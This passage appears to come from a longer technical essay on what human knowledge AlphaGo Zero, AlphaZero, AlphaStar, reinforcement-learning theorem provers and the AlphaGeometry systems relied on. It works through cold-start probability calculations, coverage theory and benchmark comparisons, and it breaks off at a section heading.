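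Chess programs had been ahead of people since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish was among the strongest. These programs achieved superhuman play by combining human chess knowledge with fast search. AlphaZero became slightly stronger without being given that knowledge. During self-play it rediscovered some of what people knew, including all 12 of the most popular human chess openings, which it played frequently. In shogi, it adopted one of the two most common openings but hardly ever played the other.

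### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero uses and that someone would have to replace before it could learn another game. The list consists of the rules, Tromp–Taylor scoring, the 19 × 19 grid that shapes the network's input, and the symmetries of the board.

This includes very little of the five human inputs. The starting model had random parameters, so it had learned nothing from people. Nobody supplied training problems either, since every game began from the same empty board and the program's own play produced every later position.

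People still had to translate each game into a form the program could handle, which took some work for chess. The chess input has 119 board-sized layers, some of which encode information that the pieces alone don't show, such as castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves. The programmers did this only once for each kind of game, whereas a theorem prover needs a new translation for every problem.

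People also made the verifier. Silver and colleagues used Tromp–Taylor scoring for the training games and Chinese rules for the matches. No person helped at test time, but the program still needed the rules to work out the positions its search examined.

AlphaZero's list leaves out the symmetries and adds two rough facts about each game: the typical number of legal moves, which sets the amount of exploration noise, and the typical game length, which determines when to stop a game that runs too long.

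### Marcus on built-in machinery

The psychologist Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this accounting leaves out the most important human contribution. He treats the ability of any person or machine as a function of its experience and its built-in algorithms, ways of representing the world, and knowledge. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. Marcus thinks Silver and colleagues were wrong to describe AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate).

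He points out that programmers wrote the tree search and that AlphaGo Zero didn't discover it by reinforcement learning. They also chose a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every point of the board and so builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it occurs. They decided to exploit symmetry in Go but not in chess. The team also knew Go well. Fan Hui was an author of the paper, and ten of the authors had worked on the earlier AlphaGo.

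Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an older DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without rules, a special representation of each game or tree search. He suspects that the older system would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to the structure that system lacked. He offers no experiment in support, but one by Silver and colleagues is consistent with his inference. They trained several network designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Changing from AlphaGo Lee's type of network to a residual one, a design from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, so the engineers' two design choices together added roughly 1,200 points.

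The *Science* paper comes closest to a reply, though it doesn't mention Marcus. Silver and colleagues concede that convolutional networks suit Go particularly well. These networks suit chess and shogi less, because a pawn's options depend on where it stands and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero nevertheless used the same network design and search in all three games. In Go it beat the earlier program that had exploited symmetry, so that built-in knowledge was unnecessary.

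This answers the charge that DeepMind tailored the machinery to Go, but not the broader claim that the machinery matters. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something doing the same job, learned as well in comparable time. The transformer-based Go program of Tseng and colleagues is only partial evidence against him. It reached an estimated top human level, but needed far more search than KataGo's convolutional network. Marcus grants that DeepMind worked sensibly by reaching a high standard first and then removing built-in components one by one, but he objects that success in one class of games doesn't show which components other tasks would need. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the related point to Scientific American that the approach depends on a clear objective.

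Much of the dispute is about what counts as human knowledge. Tree search and convolution are human inventions, so "without human knowledge" is too strong a description of a program built on them. But they are part of the learner rather than data about the game, and neither contains information about which moves are good. AlphaGo Zero had to learn that from the results of its own games. Marcus is therefore right to reject the comparison with a blank slate, but his objection doesn't refute the claim that the program used no human data.

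### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess better than people and was trained without human games. Its network may contain chess knowledge that people lack, or its advantage might come entirely from calculation. Examining the network is one way to distinguish these possibilities. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had formed there during training.

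Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lack. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in the space of such lists, so that the product v · z is high when the concept is present. To find one, they take a line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and an inferior line that it rejected. They then look for the simplest v, meaning the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, that satisfies

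v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from the rejected one. The idea is that AlphaZero preferred the first line for a reason, and that v captures the reason. For plans whose point is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

Most directions found like this are useless or already familiar. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, describes two filters for removing them. The first checks whether a concept can be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the right move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained on some of those positions and was then tested on others. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

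The second filter tests whether a concept is new. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human ones in 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could consistently reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

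Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves for some of the positions, they tried new ones. In one example, White has an obvious attack on the kingside, and most players would continue it by capturing with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

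After the teaching phase, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Schut and colleagues say that the results "suggest an improvement", and a study of four players can hardly support a stronger claim. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice with this kind of puzzle. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, not games won, and "new" means absent from a sample of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. Many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual human principles. Even so, the grandmasters could apparently learn some of them from examples, without AlphaZero's ability to search 60,000 positions a second. At least part of AlphaZero's advantage over people therefore seems to be chess knowledge that people can learn.

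## Why random play suffices in board games but rarely in proofs or programs

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games, although it chose its moves almost at random. A theorem prover or program-writing model that starts by acting at random may never earn a reward, which leaves it with nothing to learn from, a problem usually called a cold start. Go and chess avoid it because every game ends with a result, an equal opponent is always available, and the rules generate the positions to practise on. Theorem proving and programming mostly lack these properties.

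### Results, opponents and positions

Even a random game of Go has a winner, so the learner always gets examples of play that beat an opponent. Chess allows draws, but some games between random players still end in checkmate.

A proof attempt may never end. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*. A prover has to find a contradiction among three statements: P holds for 0, P holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, and P does not hold for 0. The first and third contradict each other, so one step is enough. But a prover that picks its steps at random may derive that P holds for 1, then for 2, and so on forever.

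A proof attempt stopped by a time limit contains no successful line to copy, so it teaches much less than a lost game, which records the opponent's winning moves. Zombori, Urban and Brown (2020) found in *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* that learning from all attempts which steps to prefer added a lot of noise. Their prover improved significantly when they used only successful attempts. A program that fails every test likewise gives little hint of which line to change.

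Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or a champion, and it learns most from games whose results are hardest to predict. DeepMind applied this idea in AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe weighting the choice of opponents for struggling players by x(1 − x), where x is the player's chance of beating that opponent. The weight is 0.25 for an equal opponent and about 0.01 for one that the player beats 99% of the time.

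A theorem's difficulty is fixed, so a beginner who always fails to prove it and an expert who always succeeds both learn little from trying. To keep improving, a prover needs a supply of problems at its own level.

In board games, the rules supply the problems, because legal moves from the opening position lead to every position that can arise, though the ring attack on KataGo showed that self-play can neglect some of them. The rules of logic also generate endless true statements, but nearly all are trivial or pointless, and the rules don't identify the few that mathematicians care about. Programming tasks need a description of what the program should do and tests to check it. People have to write these mathematical and programming problems or build a machine that can write them.

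### The cold-start calculation

Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and at each step only one of 100 choices is right. A prover choosing at random finds the proof with probability (1/100)^10, or once in 10^20 tries. At a thousand tries per second, that would take about three billion years.

Now suppose the prover has learned enough, from people or from earlier problems, to give each right step a probability of 0.3. It is still more likely to get each step wrong than right, but it completes the ten-step proof about once in 170,000 tries (0.3^10 is about 0.0000059), or once every three minutes at the same speed. Because the probabilities multiply, a modest improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the proof. Longer proofs are much harder for the same reason. At 0.3 per step, the prover completes a twenty-step proof only about once in 29 billion tries.

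The true odds of finding a proof are often better, because real theorems usually have more than one proof and a search can abandon a bad line early. But the odds still worsen just as quickly as proofs get longer.

Training a language model usually involves sampling a group of G answers to each problem. If each is correct with probability p, the pass@k formula gives the chance that at least one is correct:

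1 − (1 − p)^G

With G = 16, the chance of at least one success in a group is 56% for p = 0.05 and 15% for p = 0.01. For the prover that succeeds once in 170,000 tries, it is about one in 10,600, and an even chance would require a group of about 117,000 answers.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the rewards within each group. In its simplest form, each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average. If two of sixteen answers pass, the average is 0.125, so the passing answers score +0.875 and the others −0.125. If all sixteen fail, every score is 0, so the rewards do not change the model. The same happens if all sixteen pass.

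If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. AlphaStar used the same expression to weight its choice of opponents. A prover learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A decided game of self-play cannot produce such a group, because it always has one winner and one loser, like a group of two answers in which one succeeds and one fails.

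### What theory proves about the starting model

A pretrained model helps because it already gives some probability to the answers that training is meant to reach. This is called its coverage. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = max π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, π_ref is the starting model and π\* is the model that training aims for. The maximum is over all questions and answers. If π\* gives a particular proof a probability of one half and the starting model gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000. C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

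Their main negative result concerns methods that sample answers from the starting model or adjusted versions of it. To be sure of succeeding on every task of the kind they study, such a method must either check at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to C. This growth is limited because training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which restricts how much π\* can differ from the starting model.

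The proof uses a task with one hidden good answer. The starting model almost never produces it, and neither does an adjusted version unless the adjustment is already in nearly the right direction. The learner can either search the possible directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features the model uses, or keep sampling until the answer appears.

When coverage is poor, a learner needs many samples but not necessarily many checks. Foster and colleagues' algorithm samples many answers but checks one for a reward only when it differs enough from those it has already learned from. The number of samples it needs depends on C, but the number of checks does not. A faster proof checker therefore cannot solve the cold-start problem, because the learner still has to produce an answer worth checking.

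The theorem applies to a simplified model, roughly a language model in which training changes only the last layer, and assumes that a model of this form can represent π\*. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that any particular mathematical problem is this hard. The hard task consists of a single question, so the learner has no easier questions to start with. In practice, a prover may reach a hard proof by starting with easier ones.

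Coverage also differs greatly between a single step and a whole answer. If π\* gives each step twice the probability that the starting model does, C is 2 for one step but 2^100, or about 10^30, for an answer of 100 steps. In the ten-step proof with 100 choices per step, a teacher could start the learner one step from the end, then move it back a step each time it mastered the current stage. Each stage would take about 100 tries, so the whole proof would take about 1,000 instead of 10^20. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can sometimes gain a similar advantage without a teacher, using an algorithm that works backwards from the last step. The algorithm must be able to restart from partial answers, and π\* must have a convenient step-by-step form. They regard this result as a proof of concept.

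Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Coverage Principle* how pretraining produces coverage. Instead of the single worst ratio, they use a coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

The answer y comes from a reference distribution π, and π̂ is the pretrained model. Cov_N is the share of reference answers to which π̂ assigns at most 1/N of the probability that π assigns, so a lower value is better.

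Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed, a method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also prove that training a model to predict the next word tends to give it good coverage of its training data. Coverage can improve even when prediction error, as usually measured, stays high. But in their experiments on a small graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while prediction error kept falling, so a model that predicts text better is not always a better starting point.

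These results assume that the training data already include good answers to the task with reasonable probability, and that some model of the chosen type can match the data exactly. They explain how a model inherits coverage from what people wrote, but not how it could gain coverage of something the data lack. The proof that coverage is necessary is for Best-of-N, which never changes the model. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". Finding out how far training can take a model beyond its starting point requires experiments that compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

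AlphaGo Zero learned from a random start even though a random network has almost no coverage of championship Go. To earn reward, it only had to beat an opponent as weak as itself, and slightly better moves than its current ones were always within reach. A learner therefore needs coverage of the next improvement rather than of the final result.

### AlphaStar's dependence on human games

StarCraft II is a test of this explanation because it has all three advantages of a board game: a match produces a result, copies of the program can serve as opponents, and the game software generates every situation. Even so, AlphaStar relied heavily on human play. DeepMind (2019) states that its main phase of reinforcement learning started only from agents trained by supervised learning on human games.

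StarCraft players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, seeing only part of what the opponent does. AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a match involves thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Using aircraft clumsily makes it weaker, so reinforcement learning discourages it from using them at all. The program could discover their value only by building them and using them well, which takes a long and precise sequence of actions that random exploration almost never produces. Playing an equally inexperienced opponent doesn't help, because that opponent hasn't discovered aircraft either.

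Human games supplied these sequences. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then kept its choices close to those of the imitating network. It also received extra rewards for following strategies sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed the first 20 buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed:

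| Version of AlphaStar | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human-like choices | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's own Very Easy opponent scores 418, and its Elite opponent scores 603. The version without human data was therefore weaker than the Very Easy opponent. When human games supplied only the starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to imitation. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning appeared once human data also guided exploration during training.

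The experiment used one map, one pairing of the game's three factions and shorter training than the full system had. Some test opponents followed strategies that people had selected, and others came from AlphaStar's human-guided training. This choice of opponents may have put a program with unfamiliar habits at a disadvantage. The result shows that this method needed human data at this scale, but another method or a much longer run might not.

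Even with human data, AlphaStar did not clearly surpass the best players. In anonymous online games, the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of players, and the final version ranked above 99.8%. The final version's rating ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the faction it played. Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, was rated about 6,336.

### Theorem provers that learned without human proofs

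Several early theorem provers learned without any human proofs to imitate, even though theorem proving lacks the three advantages of board games and should therefore be harder to start learning than StarCraft. Each prover could prove enough theorems at the start to learn from them.

Kaliszyk and colleagues built rlCoP, which combines a simple set of proof rules with tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Their first version, which chose its steps at random, proved 434 of 2,003 problems (22%), so learning could start with many successful proofs. Adding search and a hand-written preference for positions with fewer unproved goals raised this to 770. After 20 rounds of proof search and learning from the results, rlCoP proved 1,235. A comparable prover with a search strategy designed by people proved 876, and 1,034 when allowed twenty times as many steps.

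In a larger experiment, Kaliszyk and colleagues trained rlCoP on 29,272 problems and tested it on 3,252 others. It proved 1,624 of these, 42% more than the 1,143 that the conventional prover proved with the same number of steps. Matching steps rather than time favours rlCoP somewhat, because its learned guidance slowed it to about a quarter of the conventional prover's speed in the smaller experiment.

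All the problems came from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of formal mathematics written by people. Other automatic provers had already solved them, given many strategies and generous time limits. This selection excluded the theorems most likely to leave an untrained prover without any reward.

*Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) came much closer to a true cold start. It used the proof assistant HOL Light, through the environment and benchmark from *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019). At each step, the prover chooses a tactic, a command for a standard kind of proof step, and often has to name earlier theorems for the tactic to use. It has only a few tactics to consider, but on average about 10,000 earlier theorems.

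A prover that started from a random network and learned only from the proofs it found soon stopped improving, because without new proofs it had no new training data. By the end, it could prove 7.0% of the 3,225 theorems held back for evaluation.

Bansal and colleagues fixed this with a simple lookup that compares the symbols in the current goal with those in each earlier theorem and adds the most similar theorems to the network's suggestions. In a sample of human proofs, the lookup's first 16 suggestions included 15% of the theorems the human author had used, whereas 16 random picks out of 10,000 would include about 0.16%. Adding a few irrelevant theorems does limited harm. One common tactic still worked 87% of the time with eight added, but only 6% of the time with 32. The program removed unneeded theorems from each proof before learning from it.

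With the lookup, the prover reached 56.3%, compared with 49.95% for the best network trained only to imitate human proofs and 59.9% for reinforcement learning that also used human proofs. Bansal and colleagues also tried using the lookup only once, before learning began, to find proofs for about 20% of the training theorems. This prevented the early stall, but the prover did worse than when the lookup continued throughout training.

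The prover trained on 10,214 theorems that people had stated, but never on human proofs. It could also use the definitions and theorems that came earlier in the library. Bansal and colleagues did use human proofs to choose among three versions of the lookup, by testing each version on them.

In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) describe a third prover as learning "from scratch". It works in HOL4, another proof assistant, and learns which tactics to use and when to return to an earlier point in a proof. Within ten seconds per theorem, it proved 132 of 268 test theorems, compared with the 112 that Wu and colleagues report for established automatic provers.

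Several measures made rewards less rare. Wu and colleagues chose only theorems known to be provable with the available tactics. A complete proof earned 5 or 15 points, depending on its difficulty. The prover also received 0.2 points for finishing part of a proof and 0.1 for producing new subgoals. It sometimes proved a hard theorem by luck and then couldn't repeat the proof, so the training program replayed its recent successes. The prover used earlier library theorems in its proofs, and the network that encoded mathematical expressions was first trained on 4,360 definitions and theorems from the library.

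None of these provers was superhuman. They proved about half of their test theorems, all drawn from libraries of theorems that people had already proved. Their results show that a prover doesn't need human proofs if it has enough human theorems, including some easy enough to prove at the start.

A library also shortens the proofs. Suppose the ten-step proof with 100 choices at each step reaches a useful intermediate result after five steps. If the library already states that result as a theorem, the prover can search for the two halves separately. Random search finds each half once in 10^10 tries, so finding both takes about 2 × 10^10 tries instead of 10^20. The people who wrote the library saved the provers much of the search by choosing which intermediate results to state, even though the provers were given no human proofs.

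## AlphaGeometry and training on machine-generated theorems

The early provers that learned without human proofs still practised on theorems that people had stated. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, trained only on theorems and proofs that a program had generated. Its language model learned by imitation, predicting the next word of finished proofs, and the system did not use reinforcement learning.

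AlphaGeometry still belongs in this comparison because it shows another way to train a model without human demonstrations. A symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry, derived every proof in the training data, so the model imitated only correct proofs as long as the engine was correct. This method also avoids the cold start, because the program that generates the data starts from a figure and collects whatever follows from it, so every theorem it collects already has a proof.

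### Deduction and auxiliary points

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and we want to prove that its angles at B and C are equal. A standard proof adds the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, so their corresponding angles are equal, including those at B and C. Mathematicians call D an auxiliary point because it isn't part of the original problem. The rest of the proof is mechanical, but finding D is harder because there are infinitely many points one could add.

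Trinh and colleagues used the engine for the mechanical part and a language model to choose points. One half of the engine, the deductive database, applies if–then rules about things like parallel lines and points on a common circle. The other half handles angles, ratios and distances by writing equalities as linear equations. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it derives a + c = 2b and a + c = 2d, and so b = d. The two halves run alternately until neither finds anything new, usually within seconds.

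The program that made the training data worked in five steps.

1. It built a random figure one object at a time, using actions such as taking a triangle's centroid or placing a point at a given angle.
2. The engine deduced everything that followed from the figure under its rules.
3. For each deduced fact, the program traced back through the deductions to find the conditions and steps that the fact depended on.
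4. It marked as auxiliary any points that the proof used but the statement did not need.
5. It tried leaving out auxiliary points and reran the engine, to find the smallest set that still gave a proof.

For example, suppose a random figure contains a triangle ABC and the point H where the perpendicular from B to AC crosses the perpendicular from C to AB. It also contains the points D and E where these perpendiculars meet AC and AB. The engine deduces that AH is perpendicular to BC. Stating this theorem requires only A, B, C and H, but the proof uses D and E, because the right angles at D and E place A, D, H and E on one circle and B, C, D and E on another. The training example therefore states the theorem without D and E and puts their construction into the proof. A model trained on many such examples learns which points to add.

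Trinh and colleagues ran this program on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and kept 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs needed auxiliary points. The language model had 151 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its parameters started at random values. They trained it on all the proofs, then again on the 9 million with auxiliary points.

The engine first tries to solve a new problem alone. If it fails, the model suggests a point to add to the figure, and the engine tries again. The search keeps the 512 most promising sequences of added points and runs for up to 16 rounds.

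### Problem 4 at the 2024 olympiad

AlphaGeometry 2, the next version, used the same division of labour at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved Problem 4, one of the four problems behind Google DeepMind's silver-medal score. The problem starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. I is the centre of its inscribed circle, K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and the line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. X and Y are points on BC such that the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch the inscribed circle. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

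Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that angle KIL is the difficult part, because midpoints and the centre of the inscribed circle are not closely related. A person would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 instead added a point E on the line BI, chosen so that AEB is a right angle. The midpoint of the longest side of a right-angled triangle is equally far from all three corners, so L, the midpoint of AB, is equally far from A, B and E. This gives the engine a fact about L that it can use.

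Adding E creates two pairs of similar triangles, ABE with YBI and ALE with IPC. From the ratios of their sides, the engine shows that angles AIK and AIL equal the angles of triangle XPY at Y and X, respectively. AIK and AIL make up KIL, and the third angle of triangle XPY is YPX, so KIL and YPX add up to 180°. Google DeepMind timed this solution at 19 seconds. Joseph Myers, who chaired the contest's problem selection committee, gave the proof full marks.

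### The 30-problem test

Trinh and colleagues tested the first AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from past olympiads, none of which appeared in its training data. They compared it with a series of other methods:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deductive database | 7 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure, in an existing implementation | 10 |
| Full engine (database and algebra), no auxiliary points | 14 |
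| Full engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with points from human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without training on the full set of proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the final training on auxiliary points | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems alone, and the language model's suggestions added 11. Training on proofs without auxiliary points also helped, probably because those proofs show what the engine can do, and a point is useful only if the engine can use it. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, and also solved 21 when the search kept 8 sequences instead of 512. On an easier set of 231 problems, it solved 98.7% and the heuristics solved 92.2%, so the language model mattered mostly for hard problems.

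The average gold medallist scored the equivalent of 25.9 of the 30 problems, slightly more than AlphaGeometry, but the comparison is rough. Trinh and colleagues gave people partial credit, counting 4 points out of 7 as 0.57 of a problem, while a machine got nothing for an unfinished proof, which favoured the people. Other conditions favoured the machine. Contestants read the problems in ordinary language and had 4.5 hours for three problems, usually on different subjects, without a calculator. AlphaGeometry received translated problems and ran on thousands of processors.

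The test also left out the quarter of suitable olympiad geometry problems that AlphaGeometry's language could not express, and problems that mix geometry with combinatorics. Algebra, number theory and combinatorics make up most of an olympiad paper. AlphaGeometry solved every geometry problem from the 2000 and 2015 olympiads, and the coach of the US team recommended full marks for its proofs. Full marks on those problems would have earned 14 of the 42 points in each year, enough for a medal but far too few for gold.

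### AlphaGeometry 2 and the 50-problem test

Chervonyi and colleagues extended the geometry language to cover moving points, sums of angles or lengths, and problems that require finding an unknown angle. The extended language can express 88% of all olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. They also rewrote the engine, cutting its average running time from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 on 25 problems that it can't solve alone.

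The new engine can also handle a point that has two names. Suppose the task is to prove that X, the intersection of lines a and b, lies on a circle. This may be hard to prove directly, so the model can suggest a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. It may be easier for the engine to prove that X′ lies on b. Once the engine proves this, X and X′ both lie on a and b, so they are the same point and X is on the circle.

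The training set grew to about 300 million theorems. Half of them have auxiliary points, and the figures they come from are up to twice as large as before. Several language models now search in parallel and share the facts that the engine proves.

The new test covers all 45 geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, split into 50 separate problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Its engine alone solved 16. Six of the eight failures were problems the language could not express. The other two are usually solved with advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks.

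This comparison is fairer than the first because problems that the language can't express count as failures. But the lead over the medallists is only about one problem, and Chervonyi and colleagues compared search settings on these problems, which may have raised the score a little. They also tested the system on 30 hard problems that olympiad committees had shortlisted but never used. It solved 20, but there is no medallist average for these problems.

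Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. One example is a problem from the 2009 shortlist. Lines from the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles. The task is to show that if the centres of the smaller triangles' inscribed circles form an equilateral triangle, the original triangle is equilateral too. As far as the team knew, all earlier solutions used calculation or proof by contradiction. AlphaGeometry 2 added 13 points to the diagram, most of which a person would hardly think of, and then proved the result using only angles and ratios. The proof may be new, but people had already solved the problem by other means, so it is evidence of an unusual style rather than of greater ability.

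### How much the neural network contributed

Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, solves geometry problems without auxiliary points or training data. It turns a problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows by algebra. The fact about right-angled triangles from Problem 4 makes a simple example. Put the right angle at (0, 0) and the other corners at (a, 0) and (0, b). The midpoint (x, y) of the longest side satisfies

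2x − a = 0 and 2y − b = 0

The claim that this midpoint is as far from (a, 0) as from (0, 0) is

(x − a)² + y² = x² + y²

This simplifies to a² − 2ax = 0. The left side equals −a(2x − a), so dividing it by 2x − a leaves no remainder, and the claim follows. In harder problems the polynomials can become too large for the computer's memory, and the resulting proof gives a reader little insight.

Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used it to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each, although they could not translate four of the problems for their software. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21. The title slightly overstates this result, since the average silver medallist solves 22.9, but the combination reduced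 AlphaGeometry's lead over the best method without a language model from seven problems to four. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, bringing their combined total to 27.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, eliminated the first AlphaGeometry's lead. They built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and solved 25 problems by adding random points to the diagrams. They then replaced most of the random choices with hand-written heuristics. The resulting program, HAGeo, uses no neural network and solved 28 problems within an hour and a half on 64 processor cores.

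HAGeo's heuristics look for coincidences in the figure's coordinates. For example, three lines might pass through one point, or the midpoint of a segment might lie on a circle that has no obvious connection to it. HAGeo makes up to 4,096 attempts, each time adding several such points at random and running the engine. The heuristics that Trinh and colleagues tested were fixed templates, such as adding a certain midpoint whenever two others were present, which may explain why they did much worse.

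Duan and colleagues also compared the programs on 409 olympiad-level problems, with roughly equal numbers of engine runs. AlphaGeometry solved 177, random points 204 and HAGeo 263. To fit the time limit, they cut AlphaGeometry's search from 512 sequences to 16, so its score is probably too low. AlphaGeometry also ran with its own engine, so the experiment can't separate the value of its suggestions from that of the engine. A cleaner test would run one engine with points chosen by the model, by the heuristics and at random.

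Trinh and colleagues' results come closest to such a test. On their engine, the language model was clearly better than GPT-4 or fixed templates at suggesting points, so its training was useful. Later work shows that a system can reach the same level without that training. Random points do much worse than HAGeo on harder problems. On the 71 problems of medium difficulty, HAGeo solved 36 with 8,192 attempts, and random points solved 18. On the 22 hardest, HAGeo solved two and random points solved none.

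### Later solvers that use language models

Researchers have also continued to use language models. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, which uses one model to suggest constructions and another to estimate how many steps remain, much like the two outputs of AlphaZero's network. It solved all 30 problems, each in at most 38 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. It solved 28 without the second model and 18 by deduction alone. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved all 30, so this test can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

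| System | Source of auxiliary points | Its engine alone | Full system, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | None | 14 | 21 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | Chance | 15 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 14 | 25 |
| HAGeo | Hand-written heuristics | 15 | 28 |
| TongGeometry | Language models | 18 | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several language models | 15 | 30 |

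TongGeometry relied on people more than AlphaGeometry did. It used statistics from 196 human olympiad problems to guide its search for training theorems, whereas AlphaGeometry generated random diagrams. TongGeometry's search produced 6.7 billion theorems whose proofs need auxiliary points. Human experts checked its candidate problems, and Zhang and colleagues submitted ten to competitions. One appeared in a 2024 Beijing contest that helps select China's national team, and two reached the shortlist of an American competition.

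*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, in which a language model also suggests constructions for a fast engine to test. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) still follows AlphaGeometry's training method. Its program removes the auxiliary constructions from generated problems and trains a model to restore them, but it generates only goals common in olympiads, such as proving that points lie on one line.

Chervonyi and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might help with the problems that AlphaGeometry 2 could not solve. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that InternGeometry, a system trained with reinforcement learning, solved 44 of the 50 problems. Its language model works with the engine over more than 200 steps, and the generated training problems become harder as the model learns.

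InternGeometry used 13,000 training examples, about 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2. That count excludes the data used to train its starting model, a general language model called InternThinker-32B, and that data may have included these old problems and their solutions. InternGeometry's two-problem lead is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning works better than imitation here, but it does show that far fewer geometry examples can be enough when a model starts with more general knowledge.

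### The geometry language and other human inputs

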